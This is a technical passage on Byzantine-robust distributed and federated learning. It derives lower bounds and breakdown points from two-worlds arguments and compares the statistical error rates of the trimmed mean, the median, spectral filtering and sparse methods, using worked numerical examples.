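The floor $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$ applies to one family of algorithms, in which the server combines each round's gradients using a robust rule and takes a step. The impossibility results, which all rest on one argument, also cover servers that keep a record of each worker's behaviour, ask for second derivatives, or collect the workers' entire loss functions and search them for inconsistencies.

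### Two worlds with the same messages

Suppose two possible worlds differ only in which workers are honest, and therefore in what the right answer is. In every round, each worker sends the server the same messages in both worlds. The server cannot tell which world it is in, so a single output has to be good enough for both.

Suppose the honest loss is $\frac12\|\theta-a\|^2$ in one world and $\frac12\|\theta-b\|^2$ in the other, up to constants. Any output is at least $\frac12\|a-b\|$ away from either $a$ or $b$, so in one of the worlds the excess honest loss is at least

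$$\frac{\|a-b\|^2}{8}.$$

The earlier example with the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 is a case of this, with $a = 1.5$ and $b = 2.5$, which gives 0.125.

Byzantine workers can easily make the messages match. They invent data and follow the protocol on it, answering every request exactly as an honest worker with that data would. They don't need to see anyone else's messages. The server gains nothing by running more rounds, computing for longer or demanding the raw data, because it would receive the invented data alongside the real data.

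Choosing the output at random doesn't help either, at least on average. For any output, the excess losses in the two worlds add up to at least $\frac14\|a-b\|^2$. The same bound holds in expectation for a random output, so one of the worlds has an expected excess loss of at least $\frac18\|a-b\|^2$. For example, a server that received 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 could toss a coin to choose between 1.5 and 2.5. It would be exactly right half the time, but its expected excess loss would be 0.25 in both worlds, twice the excess loss from answering 2.

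### When half the workers are Byzantine

Suppose five of ten workers are Byzantine. Five workers hold the loss $\frac12\|\theta\|^2$ and the other five hold $\frac12\|\theta-z\|^2$. Either group could be the honest one, so the correct minimizer is either $0$ or $z$. Any output has excess loss at least $\|z\|^2/8$ in one of the two cases. The adversary can choose $z$ arbitrarily far from $0$, so no algorithm can guarantee a finite $\varepsilon$.

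If more than half of the workers are Byzantine, the adversary can pick two separate groups of $n-f$ workers and use the same construction. The remaining $2f-n$ workers are Byzantine in both worlds and can stay silent.

A bound on heterogeneity would not rule this out, because the honest workers in each world agree perfectly, so $G = B = 0$. Liu and colleagues proved the limit $f < n/2$ for deterministic algorithms, and the averaging argument above extends it to randomised ones.

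The construction no longer works when $f < n/2$, because any two sets of $n-f$ workers share at least $n-2f$ members. These shared workers are honest in both worlds, so as long as honest workers' data cannot differ too much, the two correct answers cannot be arbitrarily far apart.

### The price of disagreement

Suppose now that $f$ workers hold the loss $\frac12\|\theta-z\|^2$ and the other $n-f$ hold $\frac12\|\theta\|^2$, with $f$ below $n/2$. If the $f$ workers are Byzantine, all the honest workers hold $\frac12\|\theta\|^2$ and the right answer is $0$. If the $f$ workers are honest and $f$ of the others are Byzantine, the right answer is $\frac{f}{n-f}z$. In one of these worlds, the excess loss is therefore at least

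$$\frac18\left(\frac{f}{n-f}\right)^2\|z\|^2.$$

This time the adversary cannot choose $z$ freely. When the $f$ workers are honest, the variance of the honest gradients at every $\theta$ is

$$\frac{f(n-2f)}{(n-f)^2}\,\|z\|^2,$$

and bounded heterogeneity requires this to be at most $G^2$. Substituting the largest $\|z\|^2$ that satisfies this gives

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{f}{8(n-2f)}\,G^2.$$

With 20 workers and $G^2 = 1$, the bound is 0.007 for one Byzantine worker, 0.042 for four and 0.56 for nine.

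The messages are the same as in the example that showed $\kappa \ge f/(n-2f)$, but this result covers an entire training run by any method, rather than a single output of an aggregation rule. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved a bound of this order in 2022. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) points out that their bound concerns the expected loss, and that a lower bound on an expected square does not by itself imply one on an expected length. In the two-worlds example, the triangle inequality gives a lower bound on the expected length directly. The distances from any output to the two right answers add up to at least the distance between those answers, so in one world the expected distance is at least half the distance between them.

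In the same paper's analysis of a newer training algorithm, no choice of learning rate removes the heterogeneity term from the error bound. Momentum, which replaces the latest gradient with a running average of past ones, doesn't remove it either, although it reduces the part that comes from gradient noise. The two-worlds argument explains this difference. Averaging over time reduces noise because it changes from round to round, but the disagreement between workers with different data is the same in every round, so more rounds add no information about it.

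### Why the limit can be lower than one half

Under $(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity, honest workers' gradients may differ more where their average is larger. The adversary can therefore also give the shared workers losses that barely depend on the algorithm's output.

Suppose three workers, one of them Byzantine, each report one data point $(x, y)$ for the regression loss $\frac12(\theta x - y)^2$. Worker 1 reports $(1, 0)$, worker 2 $(1, 10)$ and worker 3 $(0, 1)$. Worker 3's input is zero, so its loss is the same for every $\theta$. The right answer is therefore $\theta = 0$ if workers 1 and 3 are honest, and $\theta = 10$ if workers 2 and 3 are. In both cases $G = 0$ and $B = 1$, as in the earlier regression example. An algorithm receives the same reports in both cases, so it cannot tell which answer is right. Since the 10 could be replaced by any larger number, no algorithm can guarantee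 a bound on its error, even though two-thirds of the workers are honest.

The general version has $f$ workers with the loss $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, another $f$ with $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta-z\|^2$, and $n-2f$ with a flat loss. One of the first two groups is Byzantine. In both worlds, the honest gradients satisfy

$$V(\theta) = \frac{n-2f}{f}\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta)\|^2.$$

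The dissimilarity condition therefore holds for every $z$ as soon as $B^2 \ge (n-2f)/f$, which is the same as

$$\frac{f}{n} \ge \frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues established this fraction as the breakdown point. In their own proof, the shared workers have a slight curvature, $1/K$, and $\|z\|^2$ grows in proportion to $K$. The unavoidable error then also grows in proportion to $K$, which the adversary can make arbitrarily large.

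The breakdown point is $1/3$ for $B^2 = 1$, $1/4$ for $B^2 = 2$ and $1/10$ for $B^2 = 8$. These values come from a case where $n - 2f$ honest workers have flat losses. Only the other $2f$ workers have any information about where the minimum is, and half of them are Byzantine, so the problem is the same as with $f = n/2$.

Several earlier convergence theorems assumed that the Byzantine fraction is below a limit that either is of order $1/B^2$ or depends on the ratio $L/\mu$. Allouah and colleagues note that nobody had justified these assumptions. The breakdown point shows that some such restriction is necessary, and it may also explain why robust methods have failed in experiments where far fewer than half the workers were Byzantine.

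### The error below the breakdown point

When $f/n$ is below $1/(2+B^2)$, the shared workers cannot all have flat losses, but their losses can still be flatter than the others'. Consider 20 workers, four of them Byzantine, with $G^2 = 1$ and $B^2 = 2$:

| Number of workers | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $\frac32\left(\theta-\frac43\right)^2$ | $3\theta-4$ |
| 12 | $\frac16\theta^2$ | $\frac13\theta$ |
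| 4 | $\frac32\left(\theta+\frac43\right)^2$ | $3\theta+4$ |

If the workers in the last row are Byzantine, the honest gradient is $\theta-1$ and the right answer is 1. If those in the top row are Byzantine, the honest gradient is $\theta+1$ and the right answer is $-1$. Answering 0 leaves a squared gradient of 1 in both cases, and any other answer leaves a larger one in one of them.

We still have to check that the honest workers disagree no more than the condition permits. When the right answer is 1, the variance of their gradients is $\frac13(2\theta-3)^2$ and the limit is $1+2(\theta-1)^2$. The limit exceeds the variance by $\frac23\theta^2$, so the condition holds for every $\theta$, with equality at $\theta = 0$. By symmetry, it also holds in the other world.

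The same construction works for any $n$ and $f$ below the breakdown point. Let $p = f/(n-f)$ and $q = 1-p$ be the shares of the two honest groups, let $a$ and $b$ be the curvatures of their losses, and choose these so that $pa+qb = 1$. The outer groups have their minima at $z$ and $-z$, so the two right answers are $paz$ and $-paz$. If the honest gradient is $g$ in the world where the $-z$ group is Byzantine, the variance of the honest gradients is

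$$pq\,\|(a-b)g - abz\|^2.$$

The part with $g$ grows with the honest gradient, as $B$ permits, and the part with $z$ is fixed, so only $G$ can cover it. With $a = 1+B^2$ and $b = 1-\frac{f}{n-2f}B^2$, the condition holds for every $g$ as long as $\|z\|^2 \le G^2/(pqa^2b)$. At the largest permitted $z$, every output has, in one of the worlds,

$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\hat\theta)\|^2 \ge p^2a^2\|z\|^2 = \frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2.$$

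The curvature $b$ reaches zero exactly at the breakdown point, and there the bound becomes infinite.

The theorem of Allouah and colleagues has the same form with smaller constants. For honest losses that are $\mu$-strongly convex, it reads

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2,$$

and the corresponding bound on the squared gradient has a factor of $\frac14$. In their construction, one of the outer groups has its minimum at 0, together with the shared workers, instead of at $-z$. This halves the distance between the two right answers and so divides the error by four.

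These examples all use quadratic losses, which are among the easiest functions to minimise, so the difficulty comes entirely from not knowing which workers' losses to minimise.

### How close the known methods come

For 20 workers with $G^2 = 1$ and $B^2 = 2$, robust gradient descent with the ideal coefficient $\kappa = f/(n-2f)$ has a floor of $f/(20-4f)$ on the squared gradient. This equals the lower bound just derived, so no algorithm can have a better worst-case guarantee over this class of problems, however much memory or computation it uses.

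A rule with the ideal coefficient exists but is too slow to use. Among practical rules, *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* gives a coefficient of $2f/(n-3f)$ for its version of Huber's estimator, so the floor in this example is $2f/(20-7f)$. The table compares this estimator with the trimmed mean.

| Byzantine workers $f$ | Lowest possible guarantee | Huber-type rule | Trimmed mean |
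|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.67 | no bound |
| 3 | 0.38 | no bound | no bound |
| 4 | 1 | no bound | no bound |
| 5 | none | no bound | no bound |

With one Byzantine worker, the Huber-type rule is within a factor of 2.5 of the limit. Its guarantee fails once more than one worker in seven is Byzantine, but the true breakdown point is one in four. "No bound" means only that the convergence theorem does not apply with the proven coefficient, so the rule might still work.

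*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* calls the close match between the bounds surprising for such a simple method, since one might expect a server to gain something by tracking which worker sent what. The paper adds that with noisy gradients, the server must track identities to reach the optimal error.

These lower bounds limit the accuracy of training but not its speed. The same paper analyses an accelerated method that reaches a floor of the optimal order in about $\sqrt{L/\mu}$ steps instead of $L/\mu$, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is roughly a tenth as many when $L = 100\mu$. It requires $\kappa B^2$ to be below a stricter limit of order $\sqrt{\mu/L}$, about 0.1 in this example, instead of below 1. The two-worlds argument applies even to a server with unlimited time, so it does not show whether the slowdown factor $1-\kappa B^2$ is unavoidable.

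### Lower bounds for the worst rule

Some published lower bounds look similar but are different claims. The bound of Allouah and colleagues has the form "for every algorithm, there is a problem on which it does badly". It applies whichever aggregation rule the algorithm uses, even if it uses none.

*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound in which the adversary also chooses the aggregation rule. For every method in which the server updates the model using only the rule's outputs, there is a problem and a rule with the given $\kappa$ for which the honest gradient's length stays at least of order $\sqrt{\kappa}\,G$.

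This proof also uses two problems that the method cannot tell apart. The problems have different minimisers, and the rule is chosen to return the same vector on both. The workers' messages may well be enough to identify the problem, but the method sees only the rule's output.

The lower bound of Ruan and colleagues, which matches the floor of robust gradient descent, is also of this type. They ran a small experiment in which all workers were honest and the rule was designed to make the largest error its $\kappa$ permits. The final error grew with both $\kappa$ and $B^2$. A plain average would have made no aggregation error on the same messages, so the rule alone caused the floor.

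A bound of this kind proves that an analysis is tight, but it does not settle whether another rule could do better. It also does not show that any particular rule in use performs that badly, because the proof uses a bad rule constructed for the purpose. With one Byzantine worker among 20, the trimmed mean's actual worst case could be anywhere between the 0.06 and the 1.19 in the table.

Ruan and colleagues describe their result as a "strictly stronger characterization" than that of Allouah and colleagues, because their bound is larger when $\kappa$ is much larger than $f/(n-2f)$. This is misleading, since the larger bound applies only to a server that has to use a bad rule. Shi and colleagues are more careful, explaining that their bound is for the worst rule that meets the definition, whereas Karimireddy, He and Jaggi bounded the best rule among those that ignore workers' identities. The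 two kinds of bound have the same order for a rule whose $\kappa$ is close to $f/(n-2f)$.

### A disease that only f hospitals have seen

Suppose twenty hospitals train a diagnostic model together, and up to four may be Byzantine. One of the model's parameters, $\theta$, is the predicted risk from a certain rash. At four hospitals, the rash has been the first sign of a rare disease, so each has the loss $\frac12(\theta-1)^2$. At the other sixteen, it has always been harmless, so each has the loss $\frac12\theta^2$.

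The server cannot tell whether the four hospitals' cases are real or invented. If they are invented, the sixteen honest hospitals agree exactly, so every $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule must return their gradient. Training therefore ends at $\theta = 0$ whether or not the cases are real, just as it would if the four had reported that the rash was harmless.

If the cases are real and four of the other hospitals are Byzantine, the right answer is $\theta = 0.25$, and the excess honest loss at $\theta = 0$ is 0.031. The honest gradients have variance $G^2 = 0.1875$, so with the ideal coefficient $\kappa = 1/3$ the convergence theorem permits a long-run excess loss of $\kappa G^2/2$, which is also 0.031. A server that returns $\theta = 0$ therefore satisfies the guarantee even though it ignores every case of the disease.

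The average also conceals how unevenly the loss is distributed. Each of the four hospitals has a loss of 0.5, compared with 0.28 at the right answer, while the other honest hospitals have slightly lower losses than they would at that answer. A server that did not have to be $(f,\kappa)$-robust could answer 0.125 and limit the excess loss to 0.008 in both worlds. This is the best possible compromise, but it is still only half the true risk if the disease is real.

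One reply is that real data often contain some redundancy. If a fifth hospital reports the same cases, at least one of the five must be honest, so the server can no longer reject all the reports as fabricated. Full $2f$-redundancy is stricter and requires that the data from any twelve honest hospitals produce the same model as the data from all sixteen. At least five honest hospitals would need to have seen the disease, and the model would need to be able to tell the dangerous rash from the harmless one, so that the other hospitals' data did not conflict with theirs. Liu and colleagues note that designers can build redundancy into many applications. For hospitals, though, this could mean copying patient records between sites, which distributed training is supposed to avoid.

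Trusted data, such as a few verified records of patients with the disease, can also help the server tell the two worlds apart. Ruan and colleagues point out that such clean datasets are often unavailable. Even when the server has one, it must use the data to judge the workers' reports. In *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, for instance, the server has an auxiliary loss that approximates the honest one, but uses it to reduce the number of communication rounds, and the error floor stays at the same order. If the trusted records covered only common conditions and not the rare disease, the server still could not tell the two worlds apart, and a method that scored hospitals by their agreement with those records might give the four honest ones the lowest scores.

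## Guarantees about unseen data

The honest loss is an average over data that the honest workers already hold, so a model can have a low honest loss and still do poorly on new data. Suppose every label is the result of a fair coin toss. A model with enough parameters can memorise all the honest workers' labels, which brings the honest loss to zero. An algorithm that outputs this model has $\varepsilon = 0$ on this problem, but the model mislabels about half of all new points.

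The quantity that matters for new data is the population loss, the expected loss on a fresh point from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that the data came from:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\ell(\theta; x).$$

Nobody knows $\mathcal{D}$, which is why, as Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019), in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, explain, training minimises an average over samples instead. A bound on the population loss therefore needs an assumption that connects the samples to future data. The standard one is that every honest data point is an independent draw from $\mathcal{D}$. (Proofs can then bound the sampling error directly, as here, or go through algorithmic stability, which limits how much one data point can change the model.)

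This assumption also limits heterogeneity, because honest workers' gradients now differ only through random sampling. If the gradient on one data point has variance $V^2$, a worker's average over $m$ points has variance $V^2/m$, which takes the place of $G^2$. With more data per worker, the honest workers' gradients are more alike, so a Byzantine worker has to send a gradient closer to theirs to pass as honest.

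### The error of the trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed gradient descent with the coordinate-wise trimmed mean in this setting. For a strongly convex population loss with minimiser $\theta_*$, they proved that after enough steps

$$\|\theta_T - \theta_*\| \;\lesssim\; \frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt m} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}},$$

where $\lesssim$ hides constants, logarithms and the number of parameters $d$. The second term is the ordinary sampling error of $nm$ data points, and the first is the effect of the Byzantine workers.

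Both terms are already visible in one coordinate of one gradient. Let $g$ be the true population value. Suppose the average over all honest workers is within $t$ of $g$, and every single honest worker's value is within $s$ of it. As in the proof that bounded $\kappa$ for the trimmed mean, the sum of the surviving values differs from the honest sum by at most $3f$ terms, and each surviving Byzantine value lies between two honest ones. So all these terms are within $s$ of $g$, and

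$$|\text{CWTM} - g| \le \frac{n\,t + 3f\,s}{n-2f}.$$

For an average over all the honest data, $t$ is of order $1/\sqrt{nm}$, while for a single worker's average, $s$ is of order $1/\sqrt m$. The factor $f/n$ multiplying $s$ comes from the number of values the adversary can affect.

The proof needs even the most extreme honest worker to be close to $g$, and this is where it uses a tail assumption. Yin and colleagues assume that each partial derivative is sub-exponential, which means that for some constant $v$

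$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda(X-\mathbb{E}X)} \le e^{v^2\lambda^2/2} \quad\text{for all } |\lambda| < 1/v.$$

The probability of a large deviation then falls at least exponentially with its size. With 100 honest workers and $v = 1$, all their averages are within about $4.5/\sqrt m$ of the true value with probability 99%.

The proof about $\kappa$ used only the variance of the honest vectors, so it had to allow for the case where a few honest workers far from the rest account for all of that variance. With $\kappa$ of order $f/n$ and $G^2 = V^2/m$, the general theory gives an error of order $\sqrt{f/n}/\sqrt m$. This is ten times the $(f/n)/\sqrt m$ above when one worker in a hundred is Byzantine. Light tails make such distant honest workers very unlikely, which removes the square root on $f/n$.

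### When contamination outweighs sampling error

In the table, $n = 100$ and $m = 10{,}000$, for a total of one million data points. The last two columns cover the simplest case, estimating the mean of normally distributed data with standard deviation 1.

| Byzantine workers $f$ | Contamination $\frac{f}{n\sqrt m}$ | Sampling $\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$ | Worst average shift | Proven error bound (98% of runs) |
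|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.021 |
| 30 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.108 |

The sampling error and the contamination term are equal at $f = \sqrt n$, whatever the value of $m$. That is ten Byzantine workers here, and with 10,000 workers it would be 100, or 1% of the total. More data per worker shrinks both terms, but adding workers while keeping the Byzantine fraction fixed shrinks only the sampling error. With 30% Byzantine workers, the contamination term therefore stays at 0.003 however large $n$ is.

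Raising an input never lowers a trimmed mean, so the worst shift occurs when all $f$ Byzantine workers send enormous numbers, which makes it easy to compute. The server trims these numbers, but it also trims the $f$ lowest honest values, so the average of the rest is too high. The formula $(f/n)/\sqrt m$ is within a factor of three of this shift. The proven bound, which comes from the inequality in $t$ and $s$, is much looser. Under that bound, contamination exceeds sampling error at about three Byzantine workers instead of ten.

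### What the median adds

For the coordinate-wise median, Yin and colleagues need only the weaker tail assumption that the absolute skewness $\mathbb{E}|X-\mathbb{E}X|^3/\sigma^3$ of each partial derivative is at most some constant $S$. (The density $3x^{-4}$ from the earlier median example fails even this assumption, since its third moment is infinite.) The median also works without an estimate of $f$. However, its error has a third term, of order $1/m$.

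That term comes from the bias of the median on skewed data. The average of $m$ draws is approximately normal, and a normal distribution's median equals its mean. The Berry-Esseen theorem bounds the departure from normality by $0.4748\,S/\sqrt m$, so the median of the workers' averages can be off by about $S/\sqrt m$ standard deviations, where one standard deviation is $\sigma/\sqrt m$.

Suppose the data are waiting times from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and each worker has ten of them. The median of the workers' averages is about 0.967 however many workers there are, a bias of 0.033. With 1,000 honest workers, this bias is larger than the sampling error, which is about 0.01. With 10,000 points per worker, the bias falls to 0.00003. Yin and colleagues conclude that the median has the optimal rate when $m$ is at least of order $n$.

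There is also a condition in the median's theorem that restricts it much more than the rate suggests. It requires

$$\frac fn + \sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(1+nm\hat L D)}{n-f}} + \frac{0.4748\,S}{\sqrt m} < \frac12,$$

where $D$ is the diameter of the set of allowed parameters and $\hat L$ is a smoothness constant. For $n = 100$, $m = 10{,}000$, $f = 1$ and $\hat L D = 1$, the square root is 0.37 for a model with one parameter and 0.53 for a model with two. So with a hundred workers the theorem covers only one-parameter models. The theorem for the trimmed mean has no such condition.

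### Why no algorithm can do better

The proof of the matching lower bound is a statistical version of the argument about two worlds with the same messages. Yin and colleagues consider estimating the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, when each worker is independently Byzantine with probability $\alpha$.

Take two possible means, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. An honest worker's whole dataset of $m$ points is a single draw from a distribution $P_1$ in the first world and $P_2$ in the second. Some datasets are more likely under $P_2$ than under $P_1$. In the first world, Byzantine workers invent datasets of that kind, and in the second they invent those that are more likely under $P_1$. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are close enough, there are distributions $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ of invented datasets for which

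$$(1-\alpha)P_1 + \alpha Q_1 = (1-\alpha)P_2 + \alpha Q_2.$$

The server then receives data with the same distribution in both worlds. This is possible when the total variation distance between $P_1$ and $P_2$, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event, is $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. For normal distributions at this distance, the means are at least $2\alpha\sigma/\sqrt m$ apart. The $\sqrt m$ appears because larger datasets are easier to tell apart. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $m = 10{,}000$ and $\sigma = 1$, the server can receive the same distribution when the means are 0.0028 apart, so any estimate is at least 0.0014 away from one of the means.

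The other term needs no adversary. Even $nm$ honest data points determine a $d$-dimensional mean only to within about $\sigma\sqrt{d/(nm)}$. Together, for a constant $\sigma$, the lower bound is of order

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt m} + \sqrt{\frac{d}{nm}}.$$

In this proof, the number of Byzantine workers is random with mean $\alpha n$. Yin and colleagues believe the result extends to a fixed number but do not prove it.

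### Using the same data at every step

The argument with $t$ and $s$ treats the honest gradients at one fixed $\theta$ as averages of independent draws. In training this is true only at the starting point, because each later model depends on the same data that the workers use to compute their next gradients. Byzantine workers also influence those later models.

A bound that holds for each fixed $\theta$ can fail when $\theta$ is chosen after seeing the data. For example, there are 1,024 possible sequences of predictions for ten tosses of a fair coin. Any sequence fixed in advance gets five right on average, but a sequence picked after the tosses can get all ten right.

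The remedy is a uniform bound, which holds for all $\theta$ at once. Yin and colleagues obtain it by covering the parameter space with a finite grid, so that every $\theta$ is within $\delta$ of a grid point. They bound the error at each grid point and add up the probabilities that these bounds fail. Because the loss is smooth, moving $\theta$ by $\delta$ changes each gradient only slightly, so the bound extends to the points in between. With $\delta = 1/(nm\hat L)$, the grid has at most $(1+nm\hat LD)^d$ points.

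This number is about $10^{60}$ for ten parameters when $nm = 10^6$ and $\hat LD = 1$. But the probability of a large deviation falls exponentially, so the number enters the error only through the square root of its logarithm, which grows as $\sqrt d$. In the numerical example, the proof allows each honest average to deviate by 8.6 standard errors with one parameter and by 24 with ten, compared with about 4.5 at a single fixed $\theta$.

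Once the uniform bound holds, the rest of the proof involves no probability. The aggregated gradient is within some $\Delta$ of the population gradient at every $\theta$, so it no longer matters how the training run reached its current model. With $L$ and $\mu$ now describing the population loss and a learning rate of $1/L$,

$$\|\theta_T-\theta_*\| \le \left(1-\frac{\mu}{L+\mu}\right)^T\|\theta_0-\theta_*\| + \frac{2\Delta}{\mu}.$$

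For non-convex losses, the same approach shows that the population gradient has length at most $\sqrt2\,\Delta$ at one of the models, but doesn't identify which one. If the server returns the model with the shortest aggregate, as in *Fixing by Mixing*, the population gradient at that model has length at most $(2+\sqrt2)\Delta$.

One way to avoid the grid is to use fresh data in every round. But a worker that splits 10,000 points over 100 rounds has only 100 points per round, so its gradients are ten times noisier than if it used all its data each time. Another way is to communicate only once, as in an algorithm by Yin and colleagues. Each worker minimises its own loss, and the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the resulting models. They prove that this has the same rate as median-based gradient descent, but only for quadratic losses.

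### The cost of many parameters

For the trimmed mean, $\Delta$ has a factor of $d$. One $\sqrt d$ comes from the grid, and the other comes from adding up the errors in $d$ coordinates. In the lower bound, $d$ appears only in the sampling term.

Part of this gap is a real weakness of coordinate-wise rules. Suppose 10,000 workers, 1,000 of them Byzantine, estimate a mean with $d = 10{,}000$ independent coordinates, and each honest worker's average has standard deviation 0.01 in every coordinate. The Byzantine workers can shift the trimmed mean by about 0.002 in each coordinate by sending enormous values in all of them. This moves the whole vector by $0.002\sqrt d$, or about 0.2, whereas the sampling error is about 0.01. The trimmed mean handles each coordinate separately, so it cannot use the fact that all the errors point in one direction.

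In spectral filtering, the server computes the direction in which the received vectors vary most. If the variance in that direction is larger than honest workers could plausibly produce, the server removes or down-weights the vectors farthest out along it, then repeats the process. It stops when no direction has excessive variance.

This works because a group that shifts the average must also create variance. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of the remaining vectors is Byzantine and their mean is a distance $h$ from the mean of the rest. The variance along the line between the two means is then at least $\alpha(1-\alpha)h^2$. If the largest variance in any direction is $\lambda$, the shift $\alpha h$ is at most

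$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha\lambda}{1-\alpha}},$$

with no separate factor of $\sqrt d$. In the example, honest workers have a standard deviation of about 0.02 in their most variable direction, so Byzantine workers that stay within this limit can shift the average by at most 0.007, about a thirtieth of the shift under the trimmed mean. (The filter may also discard some honest vectors, which adds a little to the error.)

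Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues developed efficient estimators of this kind in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016). These estimators avoid the search over subsets that makes SMEA impractical, but they still need much more computation than a coordinate-wise rule. The usual way to find the most variable direction is to multiply a vector by the covariance matrix repeatedly, and each multiplication takes about two passes over all $nd$ received numbers. With thirty multiplications per direction and ten rounds of filtering, one training step takes about 600 passes, while a plain average takes one.

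Filtering doesn't always improve the rate. With independent coordinates, the contamination error of a coordinate-wise rule is of order $(f/n)\sqrt{d/m}$ and the sampling error is of order $\sqrt{d/(nm)}$. Their ratio is $f/\sqrt n$, as it was for one parameter, so with ten Byzantine workers out of a hundred, the trimmed mean's total error is within a constant factor of the sampling error for any $d$. Filtering gives large gains when $f$ is well above $\sqrt n$.

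In *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning*, Data and Diggavi (2020) used a filter at the server while workers took several local steps between messages. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) report a near-optimal rate for strongly convex losses, with a better dependence on dimension than earlier protocols. The preprint of that paper, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), leaves open whether a simple protocol could achieve the optimal rate in linear computing time, and whether it could also tolerate a high fraction of Byzantine workers.

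### Sparse models

Coordinate-wise rules become competitive again if only a few parameters matter. In sparse regression, at most $s$ of the $d$ true parameters are non-zero, as when a handful of genes affect a trait. *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2021) combined robust aggregation with penalties that favour such models, but its error bound still grew as $\sqrt d$. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (Wang, Zhang and Li, 2026) replaces the $\sqrt d$ with $\sqrt{s\log d}$.

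In their algorithm, one machine holds data of its own and also acts as the server. In each round it computes a trimmed mean $R_t$ of all the gradients, then solves

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_1(\theta) - \langle\nabla\mathcal{L}_1(\theta_t) - R_t,\,\theta\rangle + \lambda\|\theta\|_1.$$

The first term is the machine's own loss. The second corrects the slope of that loss at $\theta_t$ to equal the robust aggregate. The penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|_1$, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the parameters' absolute values, sets a parameter to zero unless a nonzero value lowers the other two terms by more than it raises the penalty. If $\lambda$ exceeds the aggregation error in every coordinate, errors in the irrelevant coordinates mostly disappear, and only about $s$ coordinates contribute to the total error. The largest error among $d$ coordinates grows as $\sqrt{\log d}$,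 and coordinate-wise rules control this maximum well.

When the server trims a fraction of order $f/n$ from each end, the error after $T$ rounds is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{s\log d}{nm}} + \frac fn\sqrt{\frac{s\log d}{m}} + \sqrt{\frac{s\log d}{m}}\left(\frac{s\log d}{\sqrt m}\right)^T.$$

For $d = 100{,}000$ and $s = 5$, $\sqrt{s\log d}$ is 7.6, while $\sqrt d$ is 316. The last term vanishes with more rounds only if $s\log d$ is below about $\sqrt m$. Ignoring constants, 10,000 points per worker allow at most eight relevant parameters out of 100,000. The method also requires the first machine to be honest and to have data from the right distribution, which is more than the standard model assumes of a server.

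Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression*, extend the method to classification with $K$ classes, where softmax regression turns a linear score for each class into a probability. The first two terms keep their form, with $\log(Kd)$ in place of $\log d$ and an extra factor of $K^{5/2}$. But the theorem requires

$$(\log d)^6\,K^{12}\,s^4\,\log(Kd)\cdot n \;\lesssim\; m.$$

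With three classes, 1,000 parameters per class and $s = 5$, the factor in front of $n$ is about $3\times10^{14}$. The hidden constant could be small, but no realistic dataset comes close to meeting the condition as stated.

It also makes having more workers a disadvantage. If the total $N = nm$ is fixed, then $m = N/n$, and the condition limits $n^2$ to a small fraction of $N$. The contamination term becomes $\frac fn\sqrt{n/N}$, up to the same factors. For a million data points with 10% of workers Byzantine, this expression is 0.001 with 100 workers, 0.003 with 1,000 and 0.01 with 10,000, while the sampling error does not change. Smaller local datasets make honest workers noisier, which can make Byzantine workers harder to distinguish from them. If the number of Byzantine workers stays fixed instead of their fraction, the term shrinks as workers are added. With $f = 10$, going from 100 workers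 to 1,000 reduces it from 0.001 to 0.0003.

### A shared representation with personal parts

When honest workers' data come from different distributions, more data per worker does not remove the disagreement between them. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, avoid the resulting error floor by changing what the workers learn together. Their model has a shared part $\phi_B$, which turns an input into a list of features, and a personal linear part $h_i$, the head, which turns the features into worker $i$'s prediction. They assume that honest data follow

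$$y = h_i^*\,\phi_{B^*}(x) + \text{noise}$$

with one true $B^*$ for everyone. In each round a worker fits its own head and sends only an update for $B$, which the server aggregates with an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule.

Suppose the input has two independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, and two honest workers have the true relations $y = x_1 + 2x_2$ and $y = 3(x_1+2x_2)$. If they train a single linear model on half the squared error, their gradients have variance 5 at every $\theta$. Now let the shared feature be $x_1 + Bx_2$, with a personal multiplier as the head. After each worker has fitted its head, its gradient in $B$ is

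$$h_i^{*2}\,\frac{(1+2B)(B-2)}{(1+B^2)^2}, \qquad h_1^* = 1,\; h_2^* = 3.$$

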